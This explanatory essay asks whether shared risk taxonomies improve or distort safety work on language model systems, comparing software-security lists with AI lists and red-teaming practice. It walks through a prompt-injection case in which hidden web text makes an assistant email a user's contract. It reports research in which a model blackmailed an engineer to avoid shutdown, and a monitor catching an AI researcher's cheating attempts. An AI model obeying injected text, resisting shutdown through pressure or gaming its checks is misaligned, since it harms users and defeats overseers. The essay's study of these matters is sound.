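# Do standardized risk taxonomies improve or distort safety work on language model systems?

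## Risk taxonomies and severity scores in software and AI

A risk taxonomy is a published list of risk categories, often arranged in levels, that many organisations can share. Software security teams have used such lists for more than twenty years. More recently, companies, standards bodies, universities and regulators have written dozens for AI. Many of these cover language model systems, meaning a language model and the software, tools and data around it. Some lists come with severity scores that rank flaws, so a team with too many to fix can decide where to start.

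People who work with risk taxonomies disagree about how useful they are. A shared list can alert a tester to a failure she had not considered, and it lets two companies discover that they have the same problem. But it may also lead people to test only for failures that have a category and fix only those with high severity scores. Most of the long-run evidence comes from ordinary software, where systems for recording and scoring flaws are much older than any in AI.

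### How a software flaw becomes a scored record

Security specialists distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products. One example is SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so a user who types part of a command can make the database reveal or delete its contents. A vulnerability is a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product, such as an SQL injection flaw in the search box of version 4.2 of an online shop's software.

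Suppose a researcher finds that search box and reports it to the company that makes the software. CVE is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. If the company has the right to issue CVE records, which makes it a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it issues one with the identifier, a short description and the affected versions. Many large vendors are CNAs for their own products.

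Someone then picks the type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the list has more than 900 weaknesses at four levels, from the abstract "pillar" through "class" and "base" to the very specific "variant". SQL injection is a base. A hurried analyst could choose the class above it, which covers all kinds of injection, but that label, though correct, would be less useful to a developer trying to work out what to change. MITRE therefore recommends using the two most specific levels wherever they fit. The CNA that published the record had supplied a type for 67% of the 39,080 records in MITRE's 2025 dataset, up from 53% in the previous year's.

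The third step is scoring. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on a few judgements, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether they need a password, and how much damage they can do. In current versions, a score of 9 or above is critical, and 7 to 8.9 is high.

A hospital or bank that buys software runs a scanner to match its installed software against the catalogue, then sorts the resulting records, perhaps thousands of them, by score. Sometimes the score determines a mandatory deadline. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Many practitioners now want more than the score. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that teams also consider whether attackers already use the flaw, how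 exposed the affected machine is, and what the business would lose.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and weakness types to CVE records. NIST used to aim to analyse every record, but on 15 April 2026 it narrowed full analysis to flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that an executive order classes as critical. The rest stay in the database under the label "Not Scheduled", and NIST will not automatically add the scores and product data that security teams sort by (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NIST also stopped routinely giving its own score where the CNA had already given one, according to The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026).

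Most records now depend on the score from the CNA, which may be the vendor itself, as eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) points out. Before the change, a buyer could often compare the vendor's score with a government analyst's. A vendor that scores its own product has an opportunity for score gaming, which means choosing a score that benefits the scorer instead of one that accurately describes the flaw, though this doesn't show that vendors do it.

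NIST cut back because it had too many records to process. In 2025 it processed nearly 42,000, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. A team would hardly need scores for the rest if it could identify those flaws, but otherwise it needs some way to rank them all. In August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

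### An assistant that emails the wrong file

Weaknesses and vulnerabilities are conditions that may never lead to anything. An incident is an event in which an attacker uses a vulnerability or the system fails on its own. Harm is the injury or loss that someone suffers as a result. An incident can occur without harm, as when a thief copies an encrypted file that he cannot read. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose and the patient takes it. Harm without an attacker is much more common with language models than with the software CVE was created to cover, where a record normally points to a defect that a vendor can patch.

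One example illustrates all four terms. An office worker asks her AI assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which she cannot see but the assistant can read. It instructs the assistant to find the latest contract among the user's files and email it to an outside address. The assistant has access to her files and email account, and it sends the contract. This is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has observed hidden instructions for AI systems on live web pages.

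The weakness here is that the model treats text it was supposed to summarise as instructions. The vulnerability is this product's combination of file access, a mail tool and no confirmation step. The incident is the email, and the harm might be a lost negotiation, or nothing if nobody opens the message.

A known change to a few lines of code fixes the shop's search box, but nobody has an equivalent fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can then do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The assistant's vendor can close the vulnerability by removing the mail tool, but the weakness remains in the model.

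### The OWASP list, and where the email belongs on it

OWASP is best known for the OWASP Top 10, a ranked list of ten categories of web application risk that it first issued in 2003. Its list for applications built on language models, the OWASP LLM Top 10, is separate and much younger. The third edition came out in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of contributors and reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. The order comes mostly from practitioners' votes and partly from incident data. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives the ten as follows, here with a gloss on each:

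1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: the system exposes confidential data through a channel nobody authorised.
3. Excessive agency: the system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.
4. Supply chain: trouble arrives with somebody else's model, training data or add-on.
5. Data and model poisoning: an attacker tampers with what the model learns from.
6. Unbounded consumption: an attacker runs up the owner's computing bill, or knocks the service over.
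7. Misinformation: false output looks credible enough for a person or a program to act on.
8. Hidden context exposure: users get hold of the instructions and tool descriptions that the developer fed to the model.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model.
10. Improper output handling: other software passes on or runs the model's output without checking it.

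The email to the outside address fits the first three categories. The web page changed the assistant's behaviour in a way its developer did not intend, which is prompt injection. A confidential contract left through an unauthorised channel, which is sensitive information disclosure. The assistant could also send mail when its task was to summarise a page, which is excessive agency. One could easily argue for the tenth category too, since the mail tool carried out the model's command without a check. If the ability to send mail came with a third-party add-on that the developer never examined, one could also argue for the fourth.

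OWASP acknowledges that its risk categories overlap, and SC Media notes that the 2026 guidance stresses how much they do. The 2025 edition had almost the same example in its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*: an assistant that should only summarise a user's mail reads a malicious message, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The entry lists prompt injection as a common trigger of excessive agency. The categories therefore describe different points on one chain of events. Injection is how the attacker got in, excess permission is why the assistant could act on the attacker's instructions, and disclosure is the result.

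In December 2025 OWASP published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, the LLM list covers models that work as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools and memory and act on other systems. An assistant that reads a page and writes a summary is a component, but once it sends an email it looks a lot like an agent. OWASP tells users with such systems to consult both lists.

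### Other lists for AI

MITRE, which maintains CWE, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, ATLAS groups attackers' "techniques" under "tactics", which are their goals at each stage of an attack, such as getting in or getting data out. An analyst using ATLAS would record the email attack as a sequence, from the planted text to the stolen file, so she would not need to choose a single category for it.

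In July 2024, NIST issued a broader document, the generative AI profile (AI 600-1), as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers twelve risks, including information security, confabulation (the model states falsehoods with confidence), harmful bias, data privacy, intellectual property and environmental impact. It is meant for organisations that have to manage all of these together, and the email would come under at least two of them.

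MLCommons, an industry consortium, built the AILuminate benchmark to measure how often a model gives hazardous answers. Its hazard categories are kinds of content, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, self-harm and unqualified specialist advice. The leaked contract barely fits these categories, because the assistant wrote nothing offensive or dangerous.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the AI Risk Repository, which gathers well over a thousand risks from other frameworks and sorts them into domains and subdomains. These categories can be used to check which risks other documents leave out. The team had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents against the subdomains. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure and lack of capability or robustness were among the best covered, while AI welfare and risks from several interacting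 AI systems were among the least covered. The ordering is rough because most of the documents were American and federal, and the model tended to rate a risk as covered when a text merely used the language of governance.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code names four "systemic risks" that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

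A frontier safety framework covers similar ground from the company's side. It is a document in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Ai2's catalogue, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, lists the early versions. OpenAI's first framework tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and Anthropic's set out four tiers of model capability with rising risk. Both companies have since rewritten their documents. One stolen contract does far less damage than the harms these frameworks cover.

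| List | Publisher | What it sorts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (August 2026) | OWASP | Security risks of applications built on language models | 10 ranked categories |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Attackers' methods against AI systems | About 15 tactics, with dozens of techniques under them |
| Generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024) | NIST | Risks an organisation should manage | 12 risks |
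| AILuminate 1.0 (December 2024) | MLCommons | Hazardous content in a model's answers | 12 hazards |
| AI Risk Repository | MIT researchers | Risks named in other frameworks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Systemic risks of the most capable models | 4 named risks |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Individual developers | Severe risks from a developer's own models | A handful, differing by company |

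The numbers in the last column are not comparable because the lists classify different kinds of things, as Ai2's catalogue of 26 taxonomies shows. Meta's Llama 2 paper describes three risk areas, all kinds of content. Anthropic's early red-teaming data has twenty tags, including "Other". (Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail.) *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists nine dangerous capabilities, including deception and long-horizon planning, while *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* classifies the ways products fail, such as by attempting something impossible. One taxonomy of privacy risks is based on 321 recorded incidents.

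Several publishers have tried to connect the lists. The 2026 OWASP edition has an appendix that maps its ten categories to nine other frameworks, though according to Invicti's list, three of the nine are OWASP's own, including AIVSS, a severity scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The networking company Cisco wrote a single list intended to cover everything. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. The report also compares Cisco's framework with others on seven dimensions. It finds no coverage of content safety in ATLAS or the OWASP lists and full coverage of all seven dimensions in Cisco's framework, a predictable result when a vendor assesses its own work. Cisco's list also simplifies by placing each technique under one objective,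 though Chang and colleagues concede that in practice a technique often serves several.

### Three uses of a list

An organisation can use a list to decide what to test, what to fix first, or what to report. Chang and colleagues suggest the first two uses for theirs, as a basis for red-team exercises and a guide to spending. Each use needs something different from a list, and a feature that helps with one can make the list worse for another.

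A red team with a week to attack the office assistant wants a long list and can tolerate overlapping categories. If the plan lists prompt injection and excessive agency separately, two testers may both find the leaking mail tool, which wastes an afternoon. A category gap, meaning a real risk that fits no category in the taxonomy or fits one only poorly, is more serious because a team that draws its whole plan from the list will not test for it.

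The length of a list doesn't help developers decide what to fix first. A score or rank gives them an order, but that order may not suit their system. Prompt injection is first on the OWASP list, so a developer who used the ranking as a work plan would spend the month training the assistant to ignore hidden text. OWASP's remedies for the hijacked mail assistant, listed under what is now the third category, take much less work: using a mail tool that can only read messages, logging in with read-only permission, or requiring the user to press "send".

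Reports are useful in aggregate only if different people file the same kind of event under the same category. Suppose three companies lose a contract in this way. One files it under prompt injection, one under sensitive information disclosure and one under excessive agency, and all three are right. Anyone who later counts the reports by category will find three different problems with one case each, so the overlap that took up the red team's afternoon now hides the pattern. Ordinary software security avoids some of this by using CVE to identify the flaw, CWE to classify its type and CVSS to score its severity, which helps set priorities. Users of the AI lists often use one set of categories for all three jobs.

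## The case that shared categories improve safety work

People who favour shared categories argue that two organisations can't compare their failures unless they use the same name for the same failure. Without comparison, in their view, neither can tell whether a problem is specific to its own product or common across the industry, and trends and gaps in testing go unnoticed. They also argue that once many organisations can see that one type of flaw causes many of their failures, they have a reason to remove the cause instead of fixing examples one at a time.

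In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft explained its decision to label its vulnerabilities with CWE types by saying that "we cannot manage what we cannot measure". MITRE hopes its annual ranking of weaknesses will help developers eliminate entire classes of defects.

*It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Watson et al., 2025) adds the economic argument that vendors keep selling unsafe software partly because customers have no way to ask for anything better. A government buyer who wants phones without a certain kind of flaw has no agreed wording to put in the contract, so vendors see little demand and assign their engineers to other work. With a common vocabulary, the buyer could specify the requirement, an auditor could check it, and a legislator could attach liability to it.

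### Memory safety at Microsoft and Google

The flaws Watson and his co-authors have in mind are also the best evidence for the argument. C and C++ programs handle memory directly, and the languages do little to stop a programmer's mistakes. A program may reserve room for 100 characters and then copy in 150, overwriting whatever is stored next to them. It may also keep using a block of memory after releasing it (a "use after free"), by which time the block may contain something an attacker put there. The category "memory safety" covers these mistakes and several related ones. They are dangerous because an attacker who controls what the program overwrites can often make it run his own code.

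Microsoft's security team has triaged every reported vulnerability in the company's products since 2004. *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that about 70% of those given a CVE identifier each year are memory-safety flaws. A Microsoft engineer's conference slides (Miller, 2020) compare the company's yearly shares from 2006 to 2019 with figures for competitors' products: about 66% for iOS 12, 72% for macOS 10.14, 60% of high-severity flaws in Chrome and 90% for Android. In their own count of 912 high- and critical-severity bugs since 2015, Chrome's developers found that around 70% were memory-safety flaws and that half of those were use-after-free bugs (Chromium, *Memory safety*).

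The figures are less consistent than they seem. Miller gives 60% for Chrome and 90% for Android, while the Chrome team gives 70% for Chrome and Google's own 2019 figure for Android is 76%. Some percentages cover all flaws and others only severe ones, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. But they were enough to show that companies with different code and staff had the same main problem.

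The category's subtypes helped engineers choose remedies, and Miller looked for a lasting fix for each. To stop programs reading memory before anything had been stored in it, one option was an allocator (the code that hands out memory) that fills every block with a starting value. He found use after free much harder to eliminate in C++. He also compared two safer languages and credited Rust with preventing a type of timing error that C# allowed.

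### Android's change of language

The Chrome bugs were spread evenly through the code, so the team couldn't fix the problem by rewriting one bad component. But many bugs had the same root causes, and Google's *An Update on Memory Safety in Chrome* (2021) raised the hope of removing a large share of them at once. Android has gone furthest towards this. Around 2019 its developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. These languages reject a faulty program before it runs or stop it at the faulty step.

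Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Android* (2024). Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share had dropped below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the smaller share is not merely the result of growth in other kinds of flaw. Google counted 27 memory-safety flaws by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year.

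This worked even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google attributes this to the limited lifetime of flaws, which people keep finding and fixing. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of $\lambda$ years, the fraction of flaws left after $t$ years is $e^{-t/\lambda}$. Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, which leaves five-year-old code with $e^{-2}$ of its original flaws, or about one in 7.4. The longer lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software give about one in 3.4. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so if a team stops adding new ones, the total will fall even if the older code isn't rewritten.

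Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in about 1.5 million lines of Rust. By late 2025 Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust and one such flaw, an overflow in an image library, which engineers caught before release. Vander Stoep calculates a density of 0.2 flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for Android's C and C++ code. He calls this a more than thousandfold reduction. The ratio is 5,000, though an estimate based on one flaw can't be precise, and researchers have had longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust figure were fifty times too low, Rust's density would still be a hundredth of that for C and C++.

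### The category and the engineering

Microsoft was using its own private taxonomy when it found that about 70% of its security vulnerabilities were memory safety issues. It had used that taxonomy for decades before it adopted the shared list, CWE, in April 2024. A large company evidently needs categories to notice such a pattern, but it can use its own.

Noticing the pattern also didn't remove the flaws. In *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), Microsoft conceded that the proportion had hardly changed in over a decade, despite its tools and guidance for developers. Watson and colleagues describe a roughly constant rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities over two decades of code audits and automated testing. By 2019 Android had a practical alternative in Rust. Safe languages such as Java and C# had existed for years, but they don't suit much of the low-level code in an operating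 system, where Rust can replace C++. Android's developers also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. In 2026 Google extended the approach to the Pixel 10's modem, where a Rust component now reads internet address lookups, according to *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026).

Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers, is a less encouraging example. Google says safer programming tools have already been remarkably successful at eliminating it. Yet it came first in MITRE's 2025 ranking, with over 3,000 more records than the year before. Some of that increase reflects the growth of the catalogue. Still, the industry has had a standard name for cross-site scripting for many years, and the name wasn't enough for companies that hadn't rebuilt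 their tools.

The engineering probably removed the flaws, while the category helped justify the expense and let Google check the result. The Android team switched languages because memory-safety flaws were becoming more costly and complex to manage, which it could hardly have known without counting them separately. It is impossible to say how much credit the category deserves, because there is no similar company that switched languages without such a category.

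The benefit of *sharing* the category has the least evidence so far. Miller's comparison across vendors helped show that the problem was general, but customer demand, the larger benefit that Watson and his co-authors expect, has not yet appeared. Google (2025) wants a common framework with several levels of assurance, so that customers can compare products' memory safety much as they compare energy efficiency. The European standards body ETSI has since published a draft specification, TS 104 198. In *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*, Eftimakis presents it as the missing common language. He writes for the CHERI Alliance, which promotes one of the competing memory-safety technologies.

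### Twenty-four AI policies in one taxonomy

In AI, the most thorough attempt at common names for risks is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech, the company Virtue AI and several other institutions. They collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 documents in which nine AI companies set out what customers may not do with their models. They read every line by hand, without using language models, and sorted the risks into 314 detailed categories, which they grouped under 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

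For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers merged both under "advice in heavily regulated industries", but kept accounting and government services as separate items below it because only Google mentioned them.

Arranging the company documents in 13 sets let the researchers count how many sets included each of the 45 broader risks. The table shows some of these counts.

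| Risk | Sets of company policies that name it |
|---|---|
| Harassment; unauthorised privacy violations | 13 of 13 |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 (all but Baidu's) |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 |
| Unsafe autonomous operation of systems | 6 |
| Disrupting social order; unfair market practices | 2 (DeepSeek's and Baidu's) |
| Non-consensual nudity | 1 (Stability AI's) |
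| Deterring people from voting or taking part in democracy | 1 (OpenAI's 2024 policy) |
| Disempowering workers | 0 |

The last row best supports the argument from comparability. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, warned against AI that worsens jobs or encourages undue surveillance of workers. No company policy in the study mentioned these harms. Someone who read only Anthropic's policy probably wouldn't notice the omission, and couldn't know that all the other companies had made it too.

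An omission doesn't always mean neglect, though. Mistral named no societal risks because it relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Stability AI has more reason than most companies to mention nudity because it makes image generators. The researchers caution that a policy's coverage of a risk doesn't measure what the company does about it, and that more coverage isn't always better, since some of the Chinese categories, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. The total of 314 categories is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers produced 132 of them by pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, and each discriminatory activity with each protected characteristic.

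### What 5,694 prompts showed

In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the taxonomy into a test with 5,694 prompts. Language models drafted requests for each of the 314 categories, human experts revised them, and the team then added versions that used uncommon dialects or claimed support from an authority. GPT-4o graded the answers using instructions that differed by category. It gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for help with the risky request, even if a warning accompanied it. Its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier researchers had reported 0.69 for a grader that used the same instructions for everything, which suggests that detailed categories help with grading as well as with choosing prompts.

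The team tested 22 models. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the requests and DBRX Instruct 15%. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the scores are of historical interest, but the results by category are still relevant because they show differences that a single overall score would hide. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing medical requests than legal ones. Many models that refused to write hate speech about age would write it about people's occupation or genetic information.

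The benchmark also showed that, across four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average refusal rate in the categories named in OpenAI's own policies fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. A customer who updated would have had trouble noticing this drop from a few conversations.

It is less clear that the newer versions were less safe. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything isn't ideal and that their test treats the model as the whole system, with no human checking its output. The regulated-advice category is based on an OpenAI rule for customers that allowed tailored medical advice if a qualified professional reviewed it, but the benchmark requires the model to refuse. A low score in this category could come from a dangerous model or from a useful one whose answers a doctor would review.

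Memory-safety flaws also share a cause that a programming language can rule out, but most AIR categories group requests by subject or potential harm. A developer who knows that a model helps with both fraud and hate speech therefore doesn't know whether one change in training would fix both. Such categories can show where a model fails, but so far AI has no equivalent of Android's results, in which a whole class of failure shrank after developers addressed its cause.

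### Competing standards and the maps between them

An obvious objection is that every attempt at a common taxonomy adds another taxonomy. The AIR researchers complained that existing policies and regulations were "siloed" and responded with a new taxonomy. Cisco did much the same a year later. A company that wants to follow a standard now has to choose between them, and two companies that choose differently are no easier to compare than before.

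Supporters reply that the lists needn't merge if somebody publishes a mapping between them. Zeng and colleagues mapped three other safety benchmarks to AIR's 45 broader categories. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32 (71%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and HarmBench 12 (26%). The mapping didn't require anyone to abandon a benchmark, and it showed that none of the three tested automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although the EU, the United States and China all name it as a risk.

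Mappings also have weaknesses. This one only maps other people's benchmarks onto the team's own taxonomy, AIR, so it could identify AIR categories that HarmBench lacked but not HarmBench risks that were missing from AIR. HarmBench focuses on catastrophic risks and was not designed to cover unfair market practices.

A match between broad categories can also hide disagreement about the specific risks within them. Every company in the AIR study prohibited harassment, but none named more than six of the 11 forms the researchers distinguished, such as doxxing and humiliation. Someone also has to keep the mapping current. OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in January 2024, and the researchers had to code the old and new versions separately. No mapping can correct inconsistent classification, as when three companies put the same kind of stolen contract under three different OWASP categories.

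Software security has partly avoided the problem because organisations have been willing to give up their own lists. Microsoft could drop its private taxonomy because CWE was already the industry standard. An AI developer that wanted to do the same would first have to choose among dozens of taxonomies.

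## The case that shared categories distort safety work

Critics of shared taxonomies think a list changes the work it is supposed to organise. Testers spend their time on the listed risks, companies improve whatever the categories measure, and people whose injuries fit no category struggle to get those injuries counted. If the whole industry adopted one list, as supporters hope, every company would have the same omissions, and comparing companies would no longer reveal them.

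These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. A longer list would give testers more to look for, but it wouldn't stop a company from training its model to pass the test for each entry.

### Testing by the list

Testers are especially likely to keep to a list if a manager checks their work against it. OWASP found that companies keep to lists too. When it asked them for data on about 30 types of weakness, they rarely reported any others.

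Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe how it happens to people who test generative AI. They interviewed 17 people in China, including red teamers at technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager. More than half had done this work for less than a year. The researchers drew their themes from the transcripts instead of fixing them in advance.

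Ren, Cheon and Li warn that compliance work based on keyword lists encourages "tunnel vision", in which teams deal only with harms that regulators or managers already recognise. One participant, an expert in risk management, tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. At a social media company, four people each took a share of a keyword list, and their meetings covered the assigned words but no broader goal.

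A keyword list is much cruder than a risk taxonomy, but the researchers also see a problem with taxonomies. Defenders can read them too, and if they know which risks the red team will try, they strengthen the system against those risks beforehand. Testing by the known categories then reveals less, and managers start asking for new attacks. The risk expert recalled a manager telling the team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any working attack documented online.

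The interviews can't show whether defenders fixed the listed risks. If they did, a test that finds nothing is good news, and the red team should move on. The manager assumed the fixes had worked, but if they hadn't, a team that follows the manager's advice may stop trying attacks that still succeed. Defenders may have blocked the familiar wording of an attack without removing the flaw behind it. Repeating the old tests in new words would help settle the matter, since if the failures came back, it would mean the defenders had blocked only the familiar wording.

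The list was only one of the things holding these teams back. One participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would go after somebody else. Red teams under such pressure would probably report little with or without a taxonomy. Ren, Cheon and Li even suggest taxonomies as one way for testers to combine strategies and find gaps in a system's defences.

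A list of model failures may also keep testers from looking beyond the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a whole plan and that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in models. They want red teams to start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Still, they want AI testers to use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, for the large part of testing that teams can structure and automate.

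An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University extends this criticism to frameworks for managing AI risk. Under many of these frameworks, a developer starts with something a model might do, works out how it could cause harm, and adds a safeguard to the model. The essay recommends starting with the harm and tracing everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, a focus on the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster. Similarly, a filter for forbidden content can stop a single dangerous answer but may do little for someone whose long conversations with a chatbot weaken the effect of its safety training.

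If a list of risks draws testers' attention away from failures it omits, testers who use the list should find fewer of those failures than equally skilled testers who don't. This criticism would be wrong if testers with the list found as many, or if the list saved them enough time to find more.

### When a category becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." To train a model against a category such as deception, a developer needs a test that stands in for the category, and there may be ways to raise the test score that have little to do with deception.

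*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test result by as much and did better on an audit.

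Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

A later experiment at the same company suggests the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude tried to improve a model's results on several public benchmarks at once. According to Anthropic, it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.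 The best methods also worked on withheld benchmarks, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, although Goodhart's law would suggest that the gains should vanish on tests Claude hadn't seen.

The two results are compatible. A model trained on one kind of scenario can learn to handle only that scenario, while a trick is less likely to pass several different tests of the same failure. Developers can probably avoid much of the problem by using many tests for each category and holding some back. They still need to watch the optimiser, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's research. All ten failures already had benchmarks, but Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have one.

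With a badly chosen metric, a high score takes no skill at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

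$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A vendor that understates the CVSS score of a flaw in its own product would be exploiting a measure in much the same way, except that a person does the optimising.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

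A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title's term to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. To find out which safety tests allow this, they combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation in the results as possible, which was about 71%. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

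Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked model capability. Tests with the same label often had quite different correlations with capability, as these pairs show. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks models in the same order as capability does, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Category | Test that follows capability | Test that doesn't |
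|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | ETHICS, on recognising moral norms (0.82) | Sycophancy (−0.67) |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough context to answer (0.77) | BBQ, ambiguous questions (−0.37) |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI, deliberately difficult language puzzles (0.82) | Jailbreak prompts written by people (−0.31) |
| Calibration | Brier score (0.96) | Calibration error (0.20) |

The last row, which uses accuracy on a knowledge test as the measure of capability, has a mathematical explanation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Let $C$ be the model's confidence and $p(C)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The Brier score, where lower is better, is

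$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(C)-C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(C)(1-p(C))\big].$$

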